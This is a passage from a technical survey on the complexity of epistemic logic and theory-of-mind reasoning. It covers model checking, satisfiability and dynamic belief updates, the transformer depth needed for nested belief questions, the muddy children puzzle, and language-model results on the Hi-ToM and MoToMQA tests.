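- Anne believes that Bob is right about coin 1 and unsure about coin 2.
- Anne believes that Bob believes that Anne is right about coins 1 and 2 and unsure about coin 3.

The formula continues like this, alternating between Anne and Bob. "Unsure" means the person considers both heads and tails possible, and "right" means the person believes whichever is true.

Anne's arrows must lead to one world where coin 1 shows heads and another where it shows tails. From each of these, Bob's arrows must lead to two worlds that differ in coin 2 and leave coin 1 unchanged, which gives four combinations, and Anne's next arrows give eight. A counterexample for Bob in the heads world doesn't work in the tails world, because his arrows from those two worlds lead to different worlds. With 20 coins, every model needs at least 2^20 = 1,048,576 worlds, though the formula contains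 only 210 claims that someone is right or unsure about a coin.

This version is for beliefs. In S5, every world has an arrow to itself, so the formula needs extra facts to mark the stages, but the number of worlds grows the same way.

A computer can still decide satisfiability with polynomial memory. It builds and checks one branch of the model at a time, erasing each before starting the next, so it never stores the whole model. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) notes that this procedure's recursion depth equals the modal depth of the formula. Memory therefore grows with the nesting, while the time can grow exponentially.

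### Limiting the depth of nesting

If nesting depth has a fixed limit, polynomial-size models are again enough. *On the Complexity of Elementary Modal Logics* (2008) proves that we can cut down any model of φ so that at most (c+1)·|φ|^c worlds lie less than c steps from the start. For a formula with 50 symbols, this bound is 7,500 worlds for c = 2 and about 31 million for c = 4, but for any fixed c it is polynomial in the length of the formula. Since a formula of order k depends only on worlds at most k steps away, satisfiability for any fixed k is in NP.

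Schröder and Pattinson (2018) extend this result to many other logics, including logics of conditionals and of agency, in *Shallow Models for Non-Iterative Modal Logics*. Their theorem requires axioms without nested operators, which excludes S5 and KD45. A similar count still works for S5 and KD45 with several agents. Anne's arrows lead to the same worlds from every world she considers possible, so the model has to branch further only where the formula switches to another agent, and each switch uses up a level of nesting.

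NP-complete problems can still be hard. Deciding whether a formula that joins plain facts with "and", "or" and "not" can be true is NP-complete, even without belief operators. To get below NP, we also have to limit the number of plain facts. Halpern showed in 1995 that satisfiability then takes linear time, though the constant factor could be huge.

Achilleos, Lampis and Mitsou (2009), in *Parameterized Modal Satisfiability*, calculated how many kinds of world formulas of a given depth can distinguish. They study K, the basic logic, which places no conditions on the arrows. Suppose there is one plain fact, such as whether the ball is in the box. Formulas of depth 0 can distinguish two kinds of world. Formulas of depth 1 can also describe which of these two kinds a world's arrows reach. The arrows can reach neither kind, only the first, only the second, or both, so there are 2 × 4 = 8 kinds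 of world at depth 1. In general, n kinds at one depth become 2 × 2^n at the next.

| Depth | Kinds of world that formulas can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 512 |
| 3 | 2^513, a number with 155 digits |

Their algorithm builds a model out of these kinds, so its running time is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting depth. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better unless P = NP, because shallow formulas can encode very large numbers. A world with no outgoing arrows represents 0. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with ones in positions 2 and 0, so a world represents 5 if it has arrows to a world for 2 and a world for 0. Six levels of nesting are enough to encode every number up to 65,536.

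These numbers can serve as variable names, so an ordinary "and, or, not" formula with 65,536 variables can be translated into a modal formula with depth 9 and a single plain fact. If the running time grew much more slowly with depth, this translation would give a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem. The proof does not apply directly to belief, because KD45 requires every world to have at least one outgoing arrow, which leaves nothing to represent 0.

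The tower requires formulas that branch as well as nest. Achilleos and colleagues also define modal width, the largest number of different subformulas at any one level of nesting. For v plain facts, width w and depth d, their algorithm takes time proportional to 2^(2v+3w) · d · w · |φ|. A chain of operators that ends in a plain fact has width 1, however long it is. With one fact, the exponential part is always 2^5 = 32, and each additional operator adds only a little work.

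### From a story to a model

The reader of a story has to work out the Kripke model. Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) does this with an event model, which lists the events that might be taking place. Each event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts the event changes. The event model also has arrows between events for each agent. An arrow from e to f means that when e happens, the agent considers it possible that f is happening.

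The product update combines a Kripke model with an event model. van de Pol and colleagues define it as follows:

- The new worlds are all the pairs (w, e) where the precondition of event e is true at world w.
- An agent has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) if that agent has arrows both from w to v and from e to f.
- A fact is true at (w, e) if e makes it true, or if it was true at w and e does not make it false.

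After move 1 of the ball story, there is only one world, with the ball in the basket, and everyone's arrow leads back to it. In move 2, Bob moves the ball to the box while Carol secretly watches from the garden. Modelling this move takes three events.

| Event | Where the ball goes | Anne's and Bob's arrows lead to | Carol's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched move (actual) | Box | Unwatched move | Watched move |
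| Unwatched move | Box | Unwatched move | No move |
| No move | Stays where it is | No move | No move |

Combining one world with three events gives three new worlds. In the actual world, the ball is in the box and Carol knows it. Anne's arrow from there leads to the world with the unwatched move. Carol's arrow from that world leads to one where the ball is still in the basket, so Anne thinks that Carol thinks the ball is in the basket.

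Move 3 also takes three events, but Bob's arrows always lead to "no move" because he has gone home. The model now has 3 × 3 = 9 worlds. Move 4 needs only two events, since only Carol knows that anything is happening, and this doubles the number of worlds to 18. Only four of the 18 can be reached from the actual world: the Cupboard, Drawer, Box and Basket worlds of the original table.

These events have no preconditions. If Anne could move the ball only from the box, move 3 would give seven worlds instead of nine, because two of the nine combine her move with a world where the ball is in the basket.

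### How a short story can produce a million worlds

If no update has more than e events, u updates can multiply the number of worlds by up to e^u. Most of the extra worlds are irrelevant in the ball story, but that isn't true of every problem. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic with S5 Models* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) gives the example of Ayla, who flips a coin, looks at it and hides the result from Blair. The event model has two events, heads and tails, which Ayla can tell apart and Blair cannot. If Ayla does this with 20 coins, Blair considers all 1,048,576 combinations possible.

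Suppose we ask whether Blair considers it possible that the coins meet a list of conditions, such as "coin 1 shows heads or coin 2 shows tails". The question has only one belief operator, but answering it means checking whether any combination of heads and tails meets all the conditions, which is NP-complete.

The general problem is harder still. In the version that Van de Pol and colleagues define, called dynamic belief update, the solver is given a starting model, a series of updates and a formula, and must decide whether the formula is true after the updates. They prove that this is PSPACE-complete by translating statements such as "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that…", where each variable is either true or false, into instances of this problem. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

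For m variables, the translation uses m updates with two events each. The updates create a group of worlds for every combination of values, and agent i's accessibility relation links groups that differ in the value of x_i. The translation replaces "for every x_i" with "agent i believes that", and "there is an x_i" with "agent i considers it possible that". Checking whether the resulting belief formula holds determines whether the original statement is true.

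The final model has exponentially many worlds, but a computer can check the formula in polynomial memory. Each world is a starting world plus a list of events, so it can go through the worlds one at a time without storing them all.

Aucher and Schwarzentruber proved that model checking in dynamic epistemic logic is PSPACE-complete in general, but their proof relied on models that leave open which of several worlds is the actual one. Van de Pol and colleagues later showed that the problem is also PSPACE-complete for single-pointed S5 models, which mark one world as the actual one.

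De Haan and van de Pol showed that the problem remains PSPACE-hard with only two agents and three plain facts, even if every update is a semi-private announcement, in which some agents learn which of two statements is true and the others learn only that they have found out. With one agent, a single marked event in each update and no changes to plain facts, the problem is in P. It is also in P for any number of agents if all the updates are public announcements. A public announcement is a single event that everyone observes, so it can remove worlds but not add any.

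### Which parts of a story make it hard

Van de Pol and colleagues used parameterized complexity to test whether theory of mind becomes intractable because of its order ("I think that you think that I think"), as many researchers assume. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved in time equal to some function of the chosen parameters times a polynomial in the input size. The function can grow very fast, but large inputs are still manageable as long as the parameters stay small.

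They consider seven parameters:

| Symbol | Parameter |
|---|---|
| a | Number of agents |
| c | Largest size of a precondition |
| e | Largest number of events in an update |
| f | Size of the formula |
| o | Modal depth of the formula (its order) |
| p | Number of plain facts |
| u | Number of updates |

The only combinations found to be tractable are those that include both e, the maximum number of events per update, and u, the number of updates. The algorithm applies all the updates and then runs ordinary model checking. Its total running time is e^u times a polynomial in the input size. The ball story has at most three events per update and three updates after move 1, so the final model has at most 27 worlds.

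Keeping other parameters small does not help in the following cases.

| Parameters that stay small | Parameters that may grow | Fixed-parameter tractable? |
|---|---|---|
| a, c, e, f, o | p, u | No, unless P = NP |
| c, e, f, o, p | a, u | No, unless P = NP |
| a, e, f, o, p | c, u | No, unless P = NP |
| a, c, f, o, u | e, p | Almost certainly not |
| c, o, p, u | a, e, f | Almost certainly not |
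| a, f, o, p, u | c, e | Almost certainly not |

"Almost certainly not" means the problem is W[1]-hard, which most theorists take as strong evidence against fixed-parameter tractability. The combinations {a, c, p} and {c, f, p, u} are still open.

The problem is hard in every row of this table even though modal depth stays small, so limiting modal depth alone does not make it tractable. It is already NP-hard at depth 1. If e and u are small, the problem is tractable at any modal depth. In this analysis, belief questions are hard because of the number of worlds that the events create.

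A problem that is easy in the complexity-theoretic sense may still exhaust people's working memory, and van de Pol and colleagues do not conclude that higher orders are easy for people. It is also unclear whether e and u are small in everyday life. Bolander needed at most four events per action to formalize false-belief tasks, but experimenters keep those stories simple. Even with four events per update, ten updates could produce 4^10 worlds, again about a million.

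The table below lists the complexity of each problem and which quantities grow in it. "Bounded" means a quantity has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the input becomes.

| Problem | Complexity | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking, fixed formula | AC0 | The model |
| Model checking, only "believes" and never under a negation | LOGCFL-complete | The model and the formula |
| Model checking, any formula | P-complete | The model and the formula, including its depth |
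| Satisfiability, one agent (S5 or KD45) | NP-complete | The formula; a model with at most \|φ\| worlds is enough |
| Satisfiability, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | The formula; the smallest model can be exponentially large |
| Satisfiability, bounded depth | NP-complete | The formula; a model of polynomial size is enough |
| Satisfiability in K, bounded depth and number of facts | Linear time | The formula; the constant factor is a tower of exponentials in the depth |
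| DEL model checking | PSPACE-complete | The starting model, the updates and the formula; the number of worlds can grow by a factor of e^u |
| DEL model checking, bounded e and u | P | The starting model and the formula |

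## Which belief questions need more layers as nesting grows

Model checking for dynamic epistemic logic is PSPACE-complete, but that result is about the hardest stories the logic can express, and false-belief tests use much simpler ones. A transformer needs no more layers at order 100 than at order 2 for some of these simpler stories, but for others it needs more layers as the story gets longer, even at order 0.

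This is possible because the order of belief can grow while serial depth stays small, and vice versa. The order of belief is the number of belief operators in a question. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another even when everything else happens in parallel.

Most of the classifications below apply a published theorem to a belief question by translating the question into the problem the theorem covers. The translations are inferences, not published results, and each depends on assumptions about the story. All the classifications concern a single forward pass with logarithmic precision.

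### Moves in plain view

Anne, Bob, Carol and Dan are in a kitchen with closed containers. Anyone in the kitchen sees every move and who else is there. Nobody outside can see in.

| Move | What happens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan puts the ball in the basket. | Anne, Bob, Carol, Dan |
| 2 | Dan leaves. Carol moves the ball to the box. | Anne, Bob, Carol |
| 3 | Carol leaves. Bob moves the ball to the drawer. | Anne, Bob |
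| 4 | Bob leaves. Anne moves the ball to the cupboard. | Anne |
| 5 | Dan comes back. Anne moves the ball to the shelf. | Anne, Dan |

Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the ball is in the basket, because move 1 is the last move that all four saw together. At any order of nesting, the answer is the place named in the last move that everyone in the question saw together.

Lei and colleagues' prompting method filters the story for one person at a time. Because anyone who sees a move also sees who else is there, each filter removes only the moves that person missed. The order of the filters doesn't change which moves remain, so a model can apply all the filters at once.

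The rule needs four assumptions:

- Everyone present at a move knows who else is present, knows that the others know this, and so on.
- People keep believing what they last saw, and expect others to do the same.
- The people in the question saw at least one move together.
- Nobody draws conclusions about moves they missed. In move 5, Dan sees the ball come out of the cupboard, so he could work out that someone had moved it and wonder whether Carol saw. The rule ignores this.

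The same rule follows from how You and colleagues define effective order. They describe each event by groups of people who share access to it as common knowledge. If an event has only one group, it supports a chain of names exactly when everyone in the chain belongs to that group.

Two questions can therefore have the same answer but different effective orders. For "Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks", moves 5, 3, 2 and 1 settle the successive prefixes, so the effective order is 4. If we reverse the names, move 5 settles what Dan thinks and move 1 settles the other three prefixes, so the effective order is 2. The answer is the basket in both cases, and the same search finds it.

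You et al. also give a program that scans the events once for each prefix. No scan uses the result of another, and only the last one supplies the answer, so even a question with full effective order can have a small serial depth. You et al. note that effective order does not establish how much computation a respondent needs.

Working backwards one person at a time can even give the wrong answer. Suppose we ask where Dan thinks Carol thinks the ball is. The right answer is the basket, because Dan missed move 2, which put the ball in the box. Working backwards gives the box instead, because it starts from move 5, the last move Dan saw, and then goes to the last earlier move Carol saw, which is move 2.

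A transformer can do the whole search with one attention head. The head scores each move by taking the move's number and subtracting 10 for every person in the question who missed that move.

| Move | People in the order-4 question who missed it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −8 |
| 3 | 2 | −17 |
| 4 | 3 | −26 |
| 5 | 2 | −15 |

Move 1 has the highest score, so the head copies "basket". In a longer story, the penalty only has to exceed the number of moves.

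With a fixed cast of characters, three layers are enough for this construction:

1. Each sentence's last position collects the words of that sentence.
2. At each move, one head per person looks up whether that person last arrived or left. The question's last position collects the names in the question.
3. The question's last position scores the moves and copies the place from the best one.

The number of heads depends on how many people are in the story, but neither the number of heads nor the number of layers depends on how many beliefs the question nests.

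The problem is in AC0 even if the number of characters can grow, because a single fixed formula describes the right answer. A place is the right answer if everyone named in the question saw a move to it and, for each later move, at least one of them missed it. The formula stays the same length however many people the question names.

If order adds no new information in these stories, a system that has learned who saw what should be able to answer questions of any order. Sulc (2026) gives a small example in *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, presented as an illustration and not as a benchmark. A network trained only on answers to order-1 questions learned who had witnessed each event, and nested belief operators over that learned relation then answered higher-order questions.

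The order of names matters again when someone watches in secret. If Carol secretly watches Anne through a window, Carol knows what Anne saw, but Anne doesn't know what Carol saw. In the notation of You and colleagues, the groups for one event form a chain in which each group watches the next. Every name in the question must belong to the same group as the name before it or to the next group along. If each person appears in only one group per event, a model can check this by comparing all pairs of neighbouring names at the same time, so this kind of secrecy doesn't make serial depth grow either.

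### Swapped cups

Now suppose five identical cups stand upside down in a row, with a coin under cup 1 and a different object under each of the others. Everyone sees this at the start. People then swap pairs of cups, and nobody looks underneath again. The assumptions about presence and persistence are the same as before.

| Swap | Cups | Who sees it | Where the coin is | Where Anne thinks Bob thinks it is |
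|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | Anne, Bob | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | Anne | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | Anne, Bob | 5 | 3 |

The last swap that Anne and Bob saw together involves cups 4 and 5, but the answer to the order-2 question is cup 3. Unlike a move, which states the ball's new place, a swap only changes the coin's place relative to where it was before, so a model has to combine all the swaps that everyone in the question saw.

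This makes even the order-0 question, "where is the coin?", a version of the word problem for five cups. The inference takes three steps:

1. By Barrington's theorem, the word problem of A5, the even rearrangements of five cups, is NC1-complete.
2. We can write each of these as exactly four swaps. Those that need fewer get an extra swap that we make and then undo. A list of n rearrangements therefore becomes a story with 4n swaps.
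3. Asking about one coin is not much easier than asking for the whole row. Five copies of the same circuit, one for each object, would find the whole row in parallel.

If one forward pass could answer the order-0 question for stories of any length, TC0 would therefore equal NC1.

Nesting changes only which swaps count. A model can mark the jointly witnessed swaps in a fixed number of layers, as in the kitchen story, and ignore the others. It must then solve the same word problem on a list that is no longer than before. Adding names to a question can even make it easier. If Dan saw only two swaps, any question that names him requires combining at most two, even if the story contains a thousand.

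The number of containers also matters. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) summarises earlier results on regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one reading. Transformers of constant depth can express all the solvable regular languages, and probably none of the others. The rearrangements of two, three or four containers form solvable groups, so a fixed number of layers is enough for them. With five or more containers, the number of layers has to grow with the number of swaps unless TC0 equals NC1.

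*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a single transformer with fixed weights can recognise any regular language by running a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with input length.

### Hearsay

In some stories, a question with only one belief operator requires a long chain of lookups. For example, Dan sees the ball go into the box. Carol asks him where it is and believes his answer, Bob asks Carol and believes hers, and Anne asks Bob and believes his. The story never repeats the location, so answering "Where does Anne think the ball is?" requires tracing her belief back through Bob and Carol to what Dan saw.

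This question has order 1, but it takes four hops, from Anne to Bob, Bob to Carol, Carol to Dan and Dan to the box. A chain of k people takes k hops. We assume that everyone reports honestly, believes what they hear and has only one source.

The story almost exactly matches the task that Sanford and colleagues studied. Suppose we shorten it to "Dan box, Carol Dan, Bob Carol, Anne Bob" and end with "Anne". Each hop then moves to the word after the name's previous occurrence, so a transformer can use pointer doubling to answer the question in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers for k people, which is four layers for 4 people and eight for 64. One attention head per layer is enough, and the amount of information at each position does not have to grow with k.

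Whether the number of layers has to grow with nesting depends on what else is fixed. It does not have to grow for one, two or three hops. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares what seven theories of transformers predict about such tasks. AC0 and TC0 both contain the task for these fixed numbers of hops. Only C-RASP, a programming language based on counting, predicts that the task is hard, because its programs cannot look something up by its content.

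When the chain length k grows with the length of the text, Sanford and colleagues' lower bound of about log k layers applies if their conjecture about networks of computers holds. They prove the bound for k that grows as some power of the text's length, up to its square root, and for models whose number of heads times width grows more slowly than k.

A second reason to expect that k hops need more layers as k grows is that the swap story is also a chain of hops. After a swap of cups 2 and 4, whatever is now under cup 2 was under cup 4 before, so we can find what is under a cup by looking back through the swaps one at a time. If a fixed number of layers could follow chains of any length, it could therefore also solve the word problem, and TC0 would equal NC1.

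For a single layer, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves without any conjecture that k attention heads, with no network after them, cannot follow k + 1 hops. The proof turns a list of k + 1 zeros and ones into a text in which following the hops reveals whether the number of ones is odd or even, and such a layer cannot compute that.

### When nesting itself takes more layers

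So far, adding names to the question has not increased the serial depth, but it can when the input is a complete Kripke model and a formula of any length.

Suppose a ball is in one of six places, and it is common knowledge that three people make particular mistakes:

- Anne is right about where the ball is, except that when it is in place 1, she thinks it is in place 6.
- Bob is right, except that when it is in place 2, he thinks it is in place 1.
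- Carol is right, except that when it is in place 6, she thinks it is in place 2.

This is an ordinary KD45 model with six worlds in which everyone is certain. If the ball is in place 1, Anne thinks it is in place 6 and thinks Bob thinks so too, but she thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks it is in place 2. Across the first five places, the chain "Anne thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks" swaps places 1 and 2 and leaves 3, 4 and 5 unchanged.

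Twelve people with suitable mistaken beliefs can produce all four swaps of neighbouring places among the first five. Any rearrangement in A5 takes at most ten such swaps, so we can write each as exactly ten swaps, or 30 belief operators. A question with 30n operators can then encode a word problem with n rearrangements. Working out nested beliefs in a fixed model with six or more worlds can therefore be NC1-complete, even if nobody is uncertain about anything. This is another inference from Barrington's theorem. Here the order of the question has to grow, and about log k layers are enough.

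Whether a belief question needs more layers as nesting grows depends on whether the order of the names matters. In the kitchen story, "Anne thinks Bob thinks" and "Bob thinks Anne thinks" always lead to the same place, and repeating a name changes nothing, so the answer depends only on which people are named. In the six-place model, "Anne thinks Bob thinks" leads from place 2 to place 1, while "Bob thinks Anne thinks" leads from place 2 to place 6, so a transformer has to account for that order to answer correctly.

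**Chains of possibilities.** "Anne considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that the ball is in the box" is true if one of Anne's arrows leads to a world from which one of Bob's arrows leads to a world where the ball is in the box. Checking a longer chain of this kind means checking whether a longer route exists that follows the arrows in their direction.

*The model checking fingerprints of CTL operators* (Krebs, Meier and Mundhenk, 2015) classifies such formulas when there is one set of arrows, which can point anywhere. Model checking is NL-complete when the formulas use only "considers possible", with or without "or". Adding "and" makes it LOGCFL-complete, because the question can branch and every branch has to succeed.

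Evaluating a plain chain of "believes" is also in NL, because the chain is false exactly when some route leads to a world where the innermost fact is false, and NL is closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers.

A chain of "considers possible" is also NL-complete for S5, if the number of people can grow with the nesting. The arrows for knowledge must go both ways, but we can still make the route one-way with the same halfway worlds that turn any model into an S5 model. At every step of the route, we replace Anne and Bob with two new people who are certain about everything else. Each of them appears only once in the question, so the route can't go back through an earlier step.

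A fact is **common knowledge** in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a Kripke model, the fact must hold in every world reachable through any number of the group's arrows. Because the arrows of S5 agents go both ways, checking this means finding which points of an undirected graph are connected. Omer Reingold proved in 2005 that this takes only logarithmic memory, which puts the problem in L.

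Endless nesting is therefore no harder, and probably easier, to check than a finite chain of "considers possible" whose length is part of the input. For belief, the arrows can point one way, so the complexity of the same question about common belief rises back to NL.

Altabaa and colleagues class both directed and undirected reachability as too hard for TC0, assuming standard conjectures. Both are in TC1, however, so Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a looped transformer with enough blank tokens needs only about log n rounds. The blank tokens provide room for a table for each part of the chain, showing whether that part leads from one world to another for every pair of worlds. With 100 worlds, each table has 10,000 entries. The tables for two neighbouring parts combine into one table for the longer part, as short records combine in pointer doubling.

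This method fails when the question alternates between "considers it possible" and "knows", as in "Anne considers it possible that Bob knows that Carol considers it possible that…". Whether "Bob knows" holds at a world depends on all of Bob's arrows from that world, so a list of pairs of worlds can no longer describe the combined effect of several operators. We would instead need to know the output set of worlds for every input set, and 100 worlds have 2^100 subsets.

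The P-completeness proof by Beyersdorff and colleagues relies on alternating questions. Their formula needs no "and", "or" or "not", but translating it to S5 with halfway worlds requires "and" and "not" to exclude worlds that do not belong to the current step.

The labelling algorithm uses a fixed number of layers per operator, so the total grows in proportion to the order. No known method needs far fewer layers for every such question, and if P ≠ NC, no method can answer them all with a number of layers bounded by a power of log n.

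Researchers have proved only a weaker result without relying on such conjectures. For every t, threshold circuits with t − 1 levels must be exponentially large to evaluate some formulas with t alternating levels of "all" and "any". In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) apply this result to school subjects, where learning a concept may require all of several earlier concepts or any one of them.

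In a tree-shaped Kripke model, "believes" means "in all of these worlds" and "considers possible" means "in at least one of these worlds", so alternating belief questions of order t include the same formulas. The theorem therefore shows that each extra order requires another level in monotone circuits, which never negate or subtract. Transformers can do both, and Liu and colleagues point out that circuits with these operations can evaluate the same formulas with far fewer levels.

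### The muddy children

The muddy children puzzle seems to require nesting that grows with the number of people. In a group of children, some have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks any child who knows whether she is muddy to step forward. All the children reason perfectly, and everyone knows it.

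In the muddy children puzzle, if m children are muddy, those m step forward in round m (*History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, 2026).

Suppose Anne, Bob and Carol are all muddy. We can write a world as three letters, M for muddy and C for clean, so MCC means only Anne is muddy.

| Event | Worlds that remain |
|---|---|
| Before the announcement | CCC, MCC, CMC, CCM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
| The father says that at least one child is muddy. | MCC, CMC, CCM, MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
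| Round 1: nobody steps forward. | MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
| Round 2: nobody steps forward. | MMM |
| Round 3: all three step forward. | MMM |

In MCC, Anne would see two clean faces and step forward in round 1. Nobody does, so all the children can rule out MCC, along with CMC and CCM. In MMC, Anne would see mud only on Bob. Once the worlds with a single muddy child are ruled out, she would know that she is muddy too and step forward in round 2. Nobody does, so only MMM remains.

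*Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) explains that each repetition of the request removes the worlds with the fewest muddy children, however many children there are. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle (work in progress)* (2023) describes an initial model with 2^n worlds for n children, so 30 children require more than a billion worlds.

Anne reasons that if she were clean, Bob would see only Carol muddy. Bob would then think that if he were clean too, Carol would have seen no mud and stepped forward in round 1. Carol's reasoning is nested inside Bob's, and Bob's inside Anne's. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, which limits how deeply each agent can reason, gives a sufficient condition for the general case. With k muddy children, a muddy child succeeds if she can reason to depth k − 1 and knows that a second muddy child can reason to depth k − 2, who in turn knows that a third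 can reason to depth k − 3, and so on.

A much simpler rule gives the same answers. A child knows whether she is muddy in round r exactly when r is greater than the number of muddy faces she sees.

To check this, suppose a child sees s muddy faces. She knows the total is s if she is clean and s + 1 if she is muddy. After r − 1 rounds in which nobody has stepped forward, no worlds with fewer than r muddy children remain. If s is less than r, the total must be s + 1, so she knows she is muddy. A clean child sees all m muddy children step forward in round m, so in round m + 1 she knows that the total is m and that she is clean. This also fits the rule, because she sees m muddy faces.

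In the example, each child sees two muddy faces and works out in round 3 whether their own face is muddy. If Carol were clean, Anne and Bob would each see one muddy face and work this out in round 2, while Carol would see two and work it out in round 3.

To apply the rule, a model has to count muddy faces and compare the result with the round number. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do this, so the problem is in TC0 even as the numbers of children and rounds grow. AC0 circuits are not enough because they cannot compare large counts.

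The shortcut works because the puzzle is symmetric. Every child sees all the others and hears the same announcements, so all worlds with the same number of muddy children behave alike. This reduces the 2^n worlds to n + 1 possible totals. *Dynamic Logic of Common Knowledge in a Proof Assistant* (2007) uses this symmetry in a computer-checked treatment of the puzzle, with statements such as "at least j children are muddy" and "exactly j children are muddy".

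If some children cannot see others, the number of muddy children no longer determines who steps forward. Suppose there are two children, and Bob cannot see Anne. If only Anne is muddy, she sees that Bob is clean and steps forward in round 1. If only Bob is muddy, he cannot rule out that the mud is on Anne, so he stays where he is.

### How many layers each kind of question needs

In the table, n is the length of the input and k is the number of nested operators or, for hearsay, the number of people in the chain. Where the table lists "about log n" or "about log k" layers, that many are enough, and fewer would be enough only if a standard conjecture were false, such as the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

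| Kind of question | What grows | Class | Layers needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in plain view | Moves, order | AC0 | A fixed number; three for a fixed cast | Inference |
| Swaps among up to four containers | Swaps, order | TC0 | A fixed number | Theorem on solvable groups; translation inferred |
| Swaps among five or more containers | Swaps everyone in the question saw | NC1-complete | About log n | Barrington's theorem; translation inferred |
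| Hearsay | People in the chain | L | ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 | Theorem on hops; translation inferred |
| "Thinks" in a fixed model, everyone certain | Order | NC1-complete from six worlds upwards | About log k | Barrington's theorem; translation inferred |
| Chain of "considers possible" | Model, order | NL-complete | About log n, with blank tokens | Theorem; extension to S5 inferred |
| Common knowledge in S5 | Model | L | About log n, with blank tokens | Reingold's theorem; translation inferred |
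| Alternating "knows" and "considers possible" | Model, order | P-complete | In proportion to k with the best known method | Theorem; layer count inferred |
| Muddy children | Children, rounds | TC0 | A fixed number | Known solution; class inferred |

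## Accuracy by order of belief when models answer directly

Until 2023, tests of theory of mind in language models mostly stopped at order 2. Two later tests, Hi-ToM and MoToMQA, included higher orders. GPT-4 did poorly on Hi-ToM's deepest questions and about as well as adults on MoToMQA. Neither result is much evidence of how well models handle deep nesting, because most questions in both tests can be answered with simpler reasoning.

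### Hi-ToM and MoToMQA

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses stories written by a program. Five people enter a room, and each may move an object to another container before leaving. A story has one to three such rounds. In half of the stories, people also make false claims about where the object is, either to everyone or to one listener, and listeners believe a speaker who left the room after them. Each story has one question for each order of belief from 0 to 4. Each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing gets 6.7% right.

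In June 2023, GPT-4 got 58.1% of all questions right when it had to choose an answer without explanation. Asking it to reason step by step raised this only to 59.9%. He, Wu and colleagues also used a stricter measure that counts an answer as correct only if the model also got every lower-order question about the same story right. By this measure, accuracy fell from nearly perfect at order 0 to nearly zero at order 4.

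GPT-4's order-4 answer matched its order-1 answer 59.8% of the time, although the correct answers match in only 22.2% of cases. Hi-ToM forms each deeper question by adding a name at the front, so the order-1 answer is what the last person named in the longer question believes. We would expect frequent matches from a model that ignores every name but the last.

The high scores came from MoToMQA, the test behind the claim that GPT-4 exceeds adults at "sixth-order" inferences. It has seven handwritten stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. Street and colleagues had the models answer directly and collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement.

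| Level in the test | Order of belief | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 54% | 96% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 95% | 52% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 73% | 79% | 57% | 82% |
| 5 | 3–4 | 82% | 77% | 59% | 98% |
| 6 | 3–4 | 93% | 71% | 41% | 82% |

Guessing gets half of these right, and GPT-3.5 did no better than that overall.

Street and colleagues took the adults' majority verdict on each statement and marked it right or wrong, so the adults' figures do not show how often a typical person was right. A statement counts as fully correct if 51% of people judged it correctly and as a failure if 49% did.

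Each level also has only 14 statements, each presented in four ways. At level 6, GPT-4 answered 52 of 56 correctly, against 46 for the adults. The two differed significantly only at level 5, where the adults did better.

### Effective order

To find out how much nesting such questions really test, You and colleagues count the events that settle the answer. They first turn the story into a list of records in order of time. The record for event t has three parts:

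- A value, such as the ball's new location.
- The people with access to that value, arranged in groups G₁ → G₂ → … → G_ℓ. Access is common knowledge within a group. An arrow means that one group can see that the next has access, but not the other way round.
- The people whose own belief changes to the new value.

A group can include someone who did not actually receive the information, if the others wrongly believe that they did.

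If a question names the people q₁, q₂, …, q_k in that order, its j-th prefix is the first j names. For example, "Where does Anne think Bob thinks Carol thinks the ball is?" has the prefixes "Anne", "Anne, Bob" and "Anne, Bob, Carol".

A record supports the first prefix if it changes q₁'s own belief. It supports a longer prefix if q₁ is actually in the outermost group and each later person is in the same group as the previous person or in the next group. For example, the structure {Anne, Bob} → {Carol} supports "Anne, Bob, Carol", because Anne and Bob can see that Carol has access. It does not support "Carol, Anne", because Carol does not know about Anne or Bob.

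Let s_j be the number of the latest record that supports the j-th prefix. The effective order is the number of different records among these:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}|

It can never exceed k, and a question with r = k has full effective order.

Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan watch together in event 6 as someone moves a cake for the last time. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has order 4, but event 6 settles all four prefixes, so s₁ = s₂ = s₃ = s₄ = 6 and r = 1. Anyone who reads the question as "where is the cake?" will still answer correctly. The kitchen-story question that names Anne, Bob, Carol and Dan in that order has r = 4.

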